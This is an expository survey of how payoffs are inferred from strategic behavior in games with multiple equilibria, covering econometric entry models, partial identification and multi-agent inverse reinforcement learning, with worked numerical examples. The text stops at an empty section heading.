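# Inferring payoffs from strategic behavior when games have multiple equilibria

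## Games, payoffs and what identification means

Inferring payoffs from strategic behavior means using what people or firms did to infer what they wanted, when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, an economist might use airlines' decisions to open and close routes to estimate how much each airline loses when a rival enters a route. Econometricians have studied the problem since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers now work on a version in which a program infers the goals of several agents from records of their actions. The problem is hard in both fields because the same goals can support several stable patterns of behavior, and theory usually doesn't determine which one the participants will settle into.

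### The parts of a game

Game theory, to which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a general mathematical form in 1944, supplies the vocabulary. A game has players, meaning whoever makes the decisions: two burger chains, say, that are each thinking of opening in the same small town. (Koh (2021) studied this contest between McDonald's and Burger King across the United States.) Each player has a set of actions, and for a chain these are to enter the town or to stay out. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for that player. For a firm one can think of profit. In general the payoff covers anything the player cares about, and machine-learning papers call it a reward. With invented numbers, and chain A's payoff first in each cell:

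| | B stays out | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **A enters** | 8, 0 | 3, −2 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If A enters, B's best response is to stay out and earn 0 rather than −2. If A stays out, B's best response is to enter. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In this town, the equilibrium is "A enters, B stays out", because A would give up 8 by staying out and B would lose 2 by entering. This is a pure equilibrium, meaning that each chain picks one action with certainty.

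The equilibrium is named after John Nash, whose *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) also lets players choose probabilities over their actions and assumes they care about their expected payoff. An equilibrium in such probabilities is called mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article uses an example to show why a player would randomize. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. An armed pursuer waits at one of the bridges, and the fugitive dies if they pick the same one. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the pursuer would move to whichever bridge the fugitive chose, and the fugitive would then move too.

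Suppose the pursuer wants the fugitive dead and doesn't care how. In the mixed equilibrium, the fugitive then takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. An observer who treated these crossings as one person's free choices would conclude that the fugitive slightly prefers the cobras. But the fugitive is avoiding the pursuer, who guards the safe bridge 40% of the time and the cobras only 26%. This dependence on the other player's behavior is the basic reason payoffs are harder to infer in a game than from a lone decision-maker's choices.

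A game also has to specify who knows what. Under complete information, all players know one another's payoffs, so each chain knows what the town is worth to the other. Under private information, a player knows something about their own payoff that the others do not, such as the rent a landlord has quoted to one chain. According to Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, the usual reason for assuming complete information in studies of entry is that the firms have reached a long-run equilibrium and know their rivals' profits in detail. That is more believable for two airlines that have flown the same route for years than for two start-ups. Koh's method avoids the choice by making only weak assumptions about what the players know. Whether information is complete or private, the researcher normally sees less than the players do.

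### What identification means

Inferring payoffs from records of many plays of a game involves two difficulties. The records are finite, and even infinitely many of them might not determine the payoffs. Economists call the second difficulty the identification problem. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, frames it roughly as whether we would know the quantity we want if we knew the whole population that the data come from and, if not, what we could learn about it. For a game, this means supposing that we know the probability of every outcome exactly and asking which payoffs could have produced those probabilities.

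The textbook case of an identification problem comes from supply and demand. In 1915, as Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted between observations, so the data traced out the supply curve. More data of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve.

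Suppose first that a firm with no rivals earns a + u if it opens in a town and 0 if it does not. The value of a is the same in every town, while u varies from town to town and is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The firm sees u, but the researcher does not. The firm opens whenever a + u is at least 0, which happens with probability (1 + a)/2. If it opens in exactly 70% of towns, a must be 0.4. Economists say that a is point identified because only one value is consistent with the data and the assumptions.

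The answer depends on what we assume about u, though. If u ranged from −2 to 2 instead, the same 70% would imply that a is 0.8. An entry decision shows only whether the payoff was above or below zero, so doubling both a and u changes nothing observable. Researchers therefore fix the spread of u in advance, which amounts to choosing the unit for payoffs.

The data and assumptions often allow more than one value of a parameter. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, explains the idea with missing data. Suppose a survey asks households whether they own a car, 80% of them answer, and half of those say yes. Owners then make up at least 40% of all households, if no nonrespondent has a car, and at most 60%, if every nonrespondent does. The range from 40% to 60% is the identified set, which contains all the values that the data and assumptions allow. Values inside it are observationally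 equivalent, meaning that they would generate the same data. Reporting 50% would require assuming that nonrespondents own cars at the same rate as respondents, and the survey provides no evidence for that assumption over others. Games with several equilibria raise a similar problem, where the missing information is how players end up in one equilibrium rather than another.

In *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, Kline and Tamer (2022) treat point identification as the special case in which the identified set contains only one value. They also warn that it can be hard to work out everything a model implies. Researchers therefore sometimes report a set that is certain to contain the true value but also includes values that a fuller analysis would rule out. A set is called sharp if it includes no such values.

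Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. If the lone firm opened in 70 of 100 towns, the usual 95% confidence interval for a would run from about 0.22 to 0.58, and with 10,000 towns and the same share of openings it would run from about 0.38 to 0.42. But the car-ownership range would still run from 40% to 60% with ten million households in the survey, and only a higher response rate or a further assumption could narrow it. Tamer quotes Charles Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" on adding assumptions: the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion.

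### Two firms and one market

The standard example in this field is an entry game between two firms, and a bare version of it is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Firms 1 and 2 decide at the same moment whether to enter a market. Let y_i be 1 if firm i enters and 0 if it stays out. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that enters earns

u_i + d_i × y_j

where j is the rival. The first term, u_i, is what the market is worth to firm i when it has the place to itself. The second, d_i, is a negative number, the amount by which the rival's presence changes firm i's payoff. With firm 1's payoff first, the game is:

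| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, u_2 |
| **Firm 1 enters** | u_1, 0 | u_1 + d_1, u_2 + d_2 |

The values u_1 and u_2 vary across markets. They are independent of each other, and each is uniform on [−1, 1]. Both firms see both values, so this is a game of complete information. The researcher sees neither and knows only their distribution. The effects d_1 and d_2 are the same in every market.

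De Paula's (2012) survey, *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, is built around the same payoff table, but its payoffs also depend on observed facts about each market and firm, such as population or the distance to an airline's nearest hub. Molinari's version includes these facts too, and gives the unobserved terms a normal distribution. Leaving out the observed facts and using uniform terms makes it possible to do the arithmetic by hand. But omitting those facts also makes the problem harder in one respect, because their variation across markets often helps researchers tell one set of payoffs from another.

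The researcher has the outcomes of a great many markets, and treats these frequencies as exact:

| Outcome | Frequency | Out of 3,200 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 0.25 | 800 |
| Both enter | 0.0625 | 200 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 0.34375 | 1,100 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 0.34375 | 1,100 |

The task is to find d_1 and d_2.

The first row does not help identify d_1 and d_2. A firm with a negative u_i stays out whatever its rival does, and at least one firm enters if either u_i is positive. Both firms therefore stay out exactly when both values are negative, which happens in a quarter of markets for any d_1 and d_2. The match with 0.25 only gives some support for the assumed distribution.

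Comparing how often firm 1 enters with and without firm 2 gives the wrong value of d_1, because it treats firm 2's presence as independent of u_1. Firm 2 is present in 1,300 of the 3,200 markets, and firm 1 enters 200 of those, or 15%. If firm 2's presence were independent of u_1, firm 1 would enter against it with probability (1 + d_1)/2, and 15% would put d_1 at about −0.69. The same calculation for firm 2 gives the same number. But two firms with effects of −0.69 would both enter only 2.4% of markets, not the observed 6.25%. Firm 1 should also enter half the markets without firm 2, since u_1 is positive half the time, but it enters 1,100 of those 1,900 markets, or 58%.

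Firm 1's entry can keep firm 2 out, so markets without firm 2 include a disproportionate number where firm 1 had a high u_1. Any workable method has to model the two decisions together. Doing so is harder because for some values of u_1 and u_2 either firm could be the only entrant, so the game has two equilibria.

### Who needs the answer

Competition economists need numbers like d_1 and d_2 to judge how a merger or a change in the law would affect a market. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) estimates a larger version of this game for US airlines and finds that American, Delta and United affect their competitors' profits differently from Southwest and the low-cost carriers. It also predicts that repealing the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted competition on routes out of Dallas Love airport, would open more routes there. *Market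 Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, by Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, adds pricing decisions and simulates the merger of American and US Airways. Researchers who study peer influence ask a similar question about, for example, students who smoke when their friends do, and de Paula's survey covers their models alongside the entry games. One of the earliest entry-type models concerned a husband and wife who each decide whether to take a job. The same problem arises in building AI systems that learn human values by watching behavior, whenever the people in the data are responding to one another. A system that treated each British driver as a lone decision-maker might infer that drivers prefer the left side of the road, when they keep left because other drivers do.

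### The order of the work

Once the game is written down, the researcher can ask what a single observed equilibrium reveals about the payoffs. The next step is to find the values of u_1 and u_2 for which the model predicts several outcomes or none, since this determines how much the researcher must assume about how players choose among equilibria. Without any such assumption, the researcher can still bound d_1 and d_2 and then tighten the bounds as far as the model allows. A researcher willing to assume that all the data come from one equilibrium should test that assumption first. The data may turn out to come from several equilibria, which sometimes helps to identify the payoffs. The same steps, with changes, apply to peer influence in large groups and to machine-learning methods that infer rewards. Prediction comes late because behavior in a changed game depends on both the payoffs and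 which equilibrium the players move to. Another late question is whether a regularity in the data reflects what people want at all, or is only a convention they follow because everyone else does.

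## What one observed equilibrium reveals about payoffs

An observer who knows exactly how players behave in one equilibrium can still attribute many different payoffs to them. Some of this ambiguity would exist even if each player acted alone.

### The ambiguity a lone decision-maker leaves

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning term for inferring a reward function from behavior. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. The agent receives a reward at every step and maximizes the total, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Economists use their own version, dynamic discrete choice, to study questions such as how workers choose between job offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline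 RL and IRL*, proves that the standard form of the economists' model and a common form of inverse reinforcement learning predict the same behavior, so data that can't distinguish two rewards under one model can't distinguish them under the other.

Adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change which choices are best for the agent if it can't end the process early, because it collects the extra 5 whatever it does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the unit, as it did for the lone firm's payoff. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

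A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a courier robot drives from a depot to a halfway point and then to a customer, gets a reward of 10 on delivery, and has γ = 0.9. The trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the halfway point has a potential of 5 and the other two places have 0, the reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the first leg and 10 − 5 = 5 for the second, so the trip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. A robot that turns back halfway loses 5 on the return and ends up with a total of 0, as before. The added terms cancel along any route and leave only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Someone watching the robot therefore can't tell whether it gets all its reward on delivery or part of it at the halfway point.

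These changes are harmless in every environment. In one particular environment, many more rewards fit the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which ones, assuming that the observer sees every optimal action in every state. A reward function then fits if and only if we can assign each state a value such that the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals that value for the observed actions and is lower for every other action. The observer learns that the other actions are worse, but not by how much. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the behavior in the same environment, since the same actions are optimal there under all the candidate rewards.

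Researchers often require only that the observed behavior be optimal, possibly tied with other behavior. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses this requirement to define the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. This is the identified set when the researcher assumes nothing else about the rewards.

### Payoffs that depend on what others do

A player in a game compares their own actions while holding the others' actions fixed, so adding any function of the others' actions to that player's payoff leaves their best responses unchanged. In the small town, chain A earns 8 if it enters alone, 3 if it enters against chain B, and 0 if it stays out. Suppose A also has a restaurant in the next town, which would lose 4 if B entered the small town, whatever A did. If B enters, A now gets −1 from entering and −4 from staying out. Entering is still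 better by 3, so A behaves as before.

But B's arrival now costs an entering A 9 instead of 5, and A would pay more for a law that kept B away. In the two-firm entry model, d_1 would still be −5, because the model sets the payoff from staying out to 0 whatever the rival does and so leaves out the loss in the next town. An estimate of d_1 measures how the rival's presence changes the gain from entering. It equals the harm the rival does only if a firm that stays out is unaffected by who else enters, and entry decisions alone can't test that assumption.

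Adding the other player's *payoff*, by contrast, can change the equilibria, because that payoff also depends on one's own action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If each player instead cares about the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating is best whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

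Potential-based shaping still leaves equilibria unchanged in games that move through states, even if each player has a different potential function. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this, and also proves that any other shaping term would change the equilibria of some game. For games played once, *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers transformations that change each player's payoffs separately, outcome by outcome. The only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game are the positive affine ones, which multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add a term that doesn't depend on that player's own action. Two games related in this way are strategically equivalent, so no equilibrium data can tell them apart.

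### Counting what a pure equilibrium restricts

Observing one equilibrium leaves far more about the payoffs undetermined than strategic equivalence does. A pure equilibrium shows only that no player would gain by deviating alone. With n players and k actions each, that gives n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each action that each player could have taken instead. The game has n × k^n payoffs, one per player for every combination of actions. For two players with ten actions each, the observer has 18 inequalities for 200 unknown payoffs. Only 20 of those payoffs appear in the inequalities, namely each player's payoffs against the action the other took, so the other 180 could be anything. With three players, there are 27 inequalities for 3,000 payoffs.

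### Mixed equilibria and the other player's payoffs

A mixed equilibrium gives equations instead of inequalities. A player who randomizes must be indifferent between the actions they use, since otherwise they would drop the worse one. This indifference depends on the other player's probabilities, so those probabilities, rather than the player's own, carry information about the player's payoffs.

Consider a driver who can pay 4 for parking or skip paying, and a warden who can patrol or stay away. The fine is 20, a patrol costs the warden 1, and catching someone is worth 10 to the warden. With the driver's payoff first:

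| | Warden patrols | Warden stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver pays** | −4, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Driver skips** | −20, 9 | 0, 0 |

The driver is indifferent when the chance of a patrol times 20 equals 4, so the warden patrols 20% of the time. The warden is indifferent when the chance of catching someone times 10 equals 1, so the driver skips 10% of the time. If the city doubles the fine to 40, patrols fall to 10% in the new equilibrium. Drivers still skip 10% of the time, so an analyst who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that they don't care about fines.

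Now suppose the observer knows the frequencies but not the payoffs. Patrols 20% of the time imply that

0.2 × (driver's loss from skipping under patrol) = 0.8 × (driver's gain from skipping otherwise)

so the loss must be four times the gain. In the table these are 16 and 4. By the same reasoning, the 10% of drivers who skip show that an unpunished offense costs the warden nine times as much as a wasted patrol. In a game with two actions each, this is nearly everything that behavior could ever show. Once we disregard the unit and any term that depends only on the other player, a player's four payoffs reduce to two gaps, and the equilibrium fixes their ratio.

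However, the observed equilibrium doesn't fix the sign of the payoff gaps. Suppose a driver prefers to skip when the warden patrols and to pay otherwise, with gaps of the same size. This driver is also indifferent when patrols happen 20% of the time, so the same frequencies are an equilibrium. But the game now has two pure equilibria as well, one where the driver skips and the warden patrols, and one where the driver pays and the warden stays away. The parking game in the table had none. Payoffs of zero everywhere also fit, as they fit any equilibrium of any game. Larger games have too few restrictions as well. When two players each mix over all ten of their actions, the equilibrium gives 18 equations for 200 payoffs.

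### Stags and hares

The unrestricted payoffs matter because they determine which other equilibria the game has. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows this with a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. Under the paper's true payoffs, shown in the table below, the hunters succeed only if they pick the same animal, and the stag is worth more. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. Suppose the observer sees (Stag, Stag). This implies only that neither hunter would gain by switching alone to the hare. The last two columns of the table give payoffs that meet this condition. Hunter 1's choice and payoff are listed first.

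| Choices | True payoffs | Stag always best | Split hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the "stag always best" game, stag is a dominant action, meaning that it is a hunter's best choice whatever the other does, and (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. (Hare, Hare) is not an equilibrium in the "split hunt" game either, but (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) are, although in the true game they are failures to coordinate.

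Suppose two villages both have the true payoffs, but one hunts stags and the other hunts hares. An observer who had fitted the "stag always best" game to the first village would have to conclude that people in the second want something different, when they only expect something different of each other. Observing both villages would rule that game out if the observer could assume that the villages have the same payoffs.

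Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap to measure the harm done by inferring the wrong payoffs. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain, under the true payoffs, by deviating alone from the behavior derived from the inferred payoffs. It is zero exactly when that behavior is an equilibrium of the true game. Suppose two programs trained on the "split hunt" payoffs settle on (Stag, Hare). Under the true payoffs, hunter 1 could gain 1 by switching and hunter 2 could gain 3, so the gap is 3.

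For a lone decision-maker, an inferred reward can justify bad actions only through ties. A constant reward, for example, is consistent with any behavior and makes every action optimal, including terrible ones, but a reward that made the observed action strictly best would remove the problem. The "split hunt" game also relies on ties, because each hunter is indifferent about switching away from (Stag, Stag). In games, though, the problem can arise without ties. If the true game were "stag always best", the observer could just as well infer the payoffs in the "true payoffs" column, and programs trained on those could settle firmly on (Hare, Hare), which isn't an equilibrium of "stag always best". In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) had already argued that rewards recovered from an equilibrium can miss much of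 the game's structure.

### Games that move through states

Freihaut and Ramponi's general result covers Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with several players, where the next state and everyone's rewards depend on what all of them do. Write π for the observed equilibrium, and a_−i for the actions of everyone except player i. The advantage A_i(s, a_i, a_−i) is what player i gains, compared with simply following the equilibrium, if the players take these actions once in state s and then go back to the equilibrium. A reward function is feasible if and only if, for every player i, state s and action a_i,

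Σ π(a_−i | s) × A_i(s, a_i, a_−i) = 0 if player i uses a_i in state s, and ≤ 0 if not,

where the sum runs over the others' actions. In words, every action in use does equally well on average against the others' equilibrium behavior, and no unused action does better.

When the equilibrium is pure, player i's rewards against the others' observed actions must take the form

V_i(s) − γ × (expected V_i(s′)) − L_i(s, a_i)

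Here V_i can be any function of the state, and L_i is zero for the observed action and zero or more for every other. The terms in V_i amount to potential-based shaping, and L_i contains the unknown sizes of the losses from deviating. A lone agent would leave the same two ambiguities. Rewards for states and actions where the *others* depart from the equilibrium don't appear at all, and those are the ones that can create or destroy equilibria. (The explicit formula printed in the paper's appendix restricts these rewards as well, but that can't be right, since its own stag-hunt examples violate it.)

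The Nash gap can become very large when there are many periods. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, two players choose between two actions in a first state, and from then on they earn 1 per period if their choices matched and 0 if not. The observer sees them match. Some feasible rewards also make mismatching an equilibrium, and players who learned from those rewards could mismatch and earn 0 forever. The gap is then on the order of 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 periods' worth of reward when γ = 0.99. Freihaut and Ramponi constructed this example as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice. As a remedy, they propose entropy regularization, which rewards players for randomizing.

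### How much data the feasible set requires

So far the observer has known the equilibrium exactly. With only a finite record of play, the observer has to estimate both the equilibrium and the feasible set. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how many rounds this takes. Two players with n actions each repeatedly play the same equilibrium, choosing independently, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The observer sees only the actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate must be within ε of the true feasible set, meaning that every game in either set has a counterpart in the other whose payoffs all differ by at most ε.

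For exact equilibria, no number of observed rounds is enough in general to determine which payoffs are feasible. Suppose the column player always takes the same action, and the row player has only ever been seen taking action 2. If the row player never takes action 1, action 2 must pay at least as much as action 1. If the row player takes action 1 once in a million rounds, the two must pay exactly the same. The records will look identical for a very long time, yet payoffs of −1 for action 1 and 1 for action 2 are feasible in the first case and far from feasible in the second.

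The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses at all has at least some known probability π_min. The number of rounds needed is then, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The first term is the time it takes to see every action. If an action comes up on average once in a thousand rounds, it takes about 3,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The second term is the time it takes to estimate the frequencies well enough, and halving ε quadruples it.

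People rarely play an exact equilibrium, and allowing for this turns out to help. In an approximate equilibrium with tolerance α, neither player could gain more than α by deviating. Very rare actions then barely affect the feasible set, and no minimum probability is necessary. The number of rounds is of the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × α)

once ε is small, roughly below 1/√n. The tolerance divides the whole expression, so going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 takes ten times as many rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better than these rates, apart from the factors mentioned. A very simple method attains them: count how often each player took each action, and report every game for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

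The number of samples needed grows with n, the number of actions, even though each player has n² payoffs, because the feasible set depends only on the two players' action frequencies. The number is higher in Markov games, where Freihaut and Ramponi obtain a bound that grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions, because the observer also has to learn which states each combination of actions leads to.

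As with the car-ownership range, more data of the same kind don't make the feasible set itself any smaller. Its size can be measured by its diameter, the largest distance between two games in it. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) gives an efficient algorithm for computing the diameter when the observer has data from several slightly different versions of a game, without any assumption about how players select an equilibrium. For a single pure equilibrium with payoffs between −1 and 1, the diameter is 2, the largest possible, because some payoffs are completely unrestricted and two feasible games can differ by 2 in the same entry.

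## Finding where a model predicts several outcomes or none

The last section derived feasible sets from watching the same players in the same game many times. Economists who study entry usually see each market only once, and payoffs differ between markets in ways they can't observe. They therefore first work out which outcomes the model allows for each combination of unobserved circumstances. In the two-firm entry example, these are u_1 and u_2, the value of the market to each firm if it is the only one there.

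### The map for the entry example

Suppose d_1 and d_2 are both −0.5, so a rival's presence costs an entering firm 0.5. A firm with u_i below 0 stays out whatever its rival does. A firm with u_i above 0.5 enters whatever its rival does, because it makes money even after losing 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, the firm enters only if the rival stays out. Since u_i is uniform on [−1, 1], these three cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and because u_1 and u_2 are independent, we can multiply:

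| | u_2 below 0 | u_2 from 0 to 0.5 | u_2 above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u_1 below 0** | Neither enters: 0.25 | Only firm 2: 0.125 | Only firm 2: 0.125 |
| **u_1 from 0 to 0.5** | Only firm 1: 0.125 | Only firm 1 *or* only firm 2: 0.0625 | Only firm 2: 0.0625 |
| **u_1 above 0.5** | Only firm 1: 0.125 | Only firm 1: 0.0625 | Both enter: 0.0625 |

In the middle cell, each firm would make money alone and lose money against the other, so "only firm 1" and "only firm 2" are both equilibria. This multiplicity region has probability d_1 × d_2 / 4, which grows as competition gets stronger. With effects of −1, it would cover a quarter of all markets.

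Adding up the other cells gives probabilities of 0.25 for neither firm entering, 0.0625 for both, and 0.3125 for each firm entering alone as the unique equilibrium. These sum to 0.9375, and the multiplicity region accounts for the remaining 0.0625. If a researcher instead assumes that each firm enters alone whenever that is an equilibrium, each does so with probability 0.375, and the four probabilities sum to 1.0625 because the calculation counts the multiplicity region twice. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, requires probabilities that sum to one.

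Of the 3,200 markets in the example, 1,100 had only firm 1 and 1,100 had only firm 2. With effects of −0.5, the model uniquely predicts 1,000 of each, so the 200 markets in the multiplicity region must have split evenly, though the model does not require an even split. If all 200 had gone to firm 1, the same payoffs would have produced 1,200 markets with only firm 1 and 1,000 with only firm 2.

### When one firm gains from the other's presence

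Now suppose firm 1 is a discount store that depends on the shoppers a department store attracts, so d_1 is +0.5. Firm 2 is the department store, which loses sales to the discounter, so d_2 is still −0.5. The discounter always enters if u_1 is above 0, never enters if it is below −0.5, and enters between those values only if the department store does. The department store behaves as before.

If u_1 is between −0.5 and 0 and u_2 is between 0 and 0.5, no pair of decisions is stable. With both stores in the market, the department store would rather leave, and then the discounter would leave too. The department store would then enter the empty market, and the discounter would follow. The driver and the warden in the parking game were in the same position, and their only equilibrium was mixed. Many entry models allow only pure equilibria, so they predict no outcome here. Under that restriction,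 the probabilities are 0.25 for neither store, 0.375 for the discounter alone, 0.125 for the department store alone and 0.1875 for both, which sum to 0.9375 rather than 1.

### Incoherent and incomplete models

A model is incoherent if it predicts no outcome for some circumstances that have a positive probability, and incomplete if it predicts more than one. Incompleteness in this sense is unrelated to private information, which neither firm in the entry example has. Chesher and Rosen (2012), in *Simultaneous equations models for discrete outcomes*, apply the terms both to a single set of payoffs and to a whole model, which is a collection of candidate payoffs. They call the whole model incomplete or incoherent if at least one candidate is. An entry model that leaves the signs of d_1 and d_2 open is therefore both, although it is at most one of the two for any particular pair of effects.

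Econometricians at first treated predicting several outcomes and predicting none as one defect to rule out. *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System* (Heckman, 1978) studies yes-or-no variables that depend on whether a continuous quantity crosses a threshold. In one example, a US state passes an antidiscrimination law if public sentiment toward Black residents is favorable enough. Suppose the law also changed sentiment. If it improved sentiment, the model would allow two outcomes for a state just below the threshold, since the state would have too little support to pass a law, but a law would create enough support to keep it. If the law caused a backlash, the model would allow no outcome for a state just above the threshold, since the state would have enough support for the law only while it didn't have one.

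In the 1977 working paper, Heckman proves that the probabilities of "law" and "no law" sum to more than one when the model predicts both outcomes and to less than one when it predicts neither. Heckman's "Principal Assumption" excludes both cases by requiring that the law have no net effect on the quantity that decides whether there is a law. In *Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes*, Monfort, Gourieroux and Laffont (1980) generalized this assumption into "coherency conditions". These are necessary and sufficient for a piecewise linear model to have a reduced form, a rule that assigns exactly one outcome to each combination of inputs.

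In the entry game, the condition is that d_1 × d_2 = 0, so at least one firm's payoff must not depend on whether the other enters. As Molinari recounts, Bjorn and Vuong objected in 1984 that this removes the interaction the researcher wants to measure. The condition also fits the example's data badly. If d_2 is 0, d_1 would have to be −0.75 to match how often both firms enter. Firm 1 would then enter alone in 25% of markets, but it actually does so in 34%.

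Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, separated models that predict several outcomes from models that predict none, and showed that an incomplete model can still identify payoffs. In the middle cell of the table, the model predicts that exactly one firm enters, but not which one. In a paper from the 1980s or 1990s, "coherent" may have its older meaning, that the model has exactly one outcome for every input. Lewbel (2007), in *Coherency and Completeness of Structural Models Containing a Dummy Endogenous Variable*, calls such a model "complete and coherent".

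An incoherent model needs some further rule, because every real market ends up with some outcome. Chesher and Rosen compare several rules, and the two stores show how much the choice matters. A researcher could assume that the circumstances with no solution never occur and rescale the rest, which raises the probability of the discounter alone from 0.375 to 0.4. Or the researcher could assume that anything may happen in those circumstances, in which case that probability lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. A third rule also drops the circumstances with several solutions. That makes maximum likelihood possible, but in the original example with two negative effects it would mean that neither firm enters 26.7% of markets, when the data show 25%. (The fourth possibility, recording "no outcome" as an observation, is rarely of use because such observations don't exist.)

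### Pooling the outcomes that equilibria share

Both equilibria in the multiplicity region of the entry example have exactly one entrant. The model therefore gives definite probabilities for the number of entrants (0.25 for none, 0.6875 for one and 0.0625 for two), but not for which firm enters alone. Bresnahan and Reiss used this fact to study entry by car dealers. Their *Empirical models of discrete games* (1991) covers the econometrics of such games more generally.

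Both firms enter when each can make money against the other, which has probability (1 + d_1)/2 × (1 + d_2)/2. Setting this equal to the observed 0.0625 gives

(1 + d_1)(1 + d_2) = 0.25

If we assume the firms are alike, d_1 and d_2 are both −0.5. Without that assumption, every point on a curve fits, including −0.2 for one firm and −0.6875 for the other. We can't distinguish these pairs using only the number of entrants, because it doesn't show which firm entered. But data on how often each firm enters alone rule out part of the curve, as the section on bounds will show.

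Facts about the markets can also help. Suppose that in towns near firm 1's warehouse, its payoff from entering is higher by some unknown amount, and that neither firm enters 20% of these towns. Since (1 − 0.2)/2 × 1/2 = 0.2, the warehouse must be worth 0.2 to firm 1. If both firms enter 8.75% of these towns, then

(1.2 + d_1)(1 + d_2) = 0.35

Subtracting the first equation leaves 0.2 × (1 + d_2) = 0.1, so d_2 is −0.5, and d_1 is too. Pooling the two one-entrant outcomes identifies both effects without assuming which firm enters a contested market.

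This depends on the firms playing pure equilibria. The multiplicity region also has a mixed equilibrium, in which sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. If the firms always played it there, both would enter 7.8% of the original markets instead of 6.25%, and a researcher who assumed pure equilibria and identical firms would estimate the effects at −0.44. But neither firm would enter about 26.6% of markets, which would be some sign that something was wrong.

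With more potential entrants, even pure equilibria can differ in how many firms enter. Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice*, reexamine Michael Mazzeo's data on low- and high-quality motels at 492 rural exits from US interstate highways. In one of their illustrations, each low-quality motel lowers a low-quality rival's profit by 1.5 and a high-quality rival's by 2. Each high-quality motel lowers a low-quality rival's profit by 0.75 and a high-quality rival's by 0.8.

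The same exit can support either one motel or two. Suppose the first low-quality motel would earn 1 and the first high-quality motel would earn 1.2. One low-quality motel is an equilibrium, because a second would earn −0.5 and a high-quality one −0.8. Two high-quality motels are also an equilibrium, because each earns 0.4, while a third would earn −0.4 and a low-quality newcomer −0.5. A low-quality motel lowers a high-quality one's payoff by more than two high-quality motels lower each other's, so the number of entrants depends on which type enters. In another of Chesher and Rosen's illustrations, where motels hurt their own kind more than the other kind, the total number of motels is again the same in every equilibrium. A researcher who relies on the total is therefore limiting in advance how differently the firms can affect each other. With only two firms that hurt each other, the total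 doesn't vary across equilibria, however unequal d_1 and d_2 are.

### Where pooling reveals nothing

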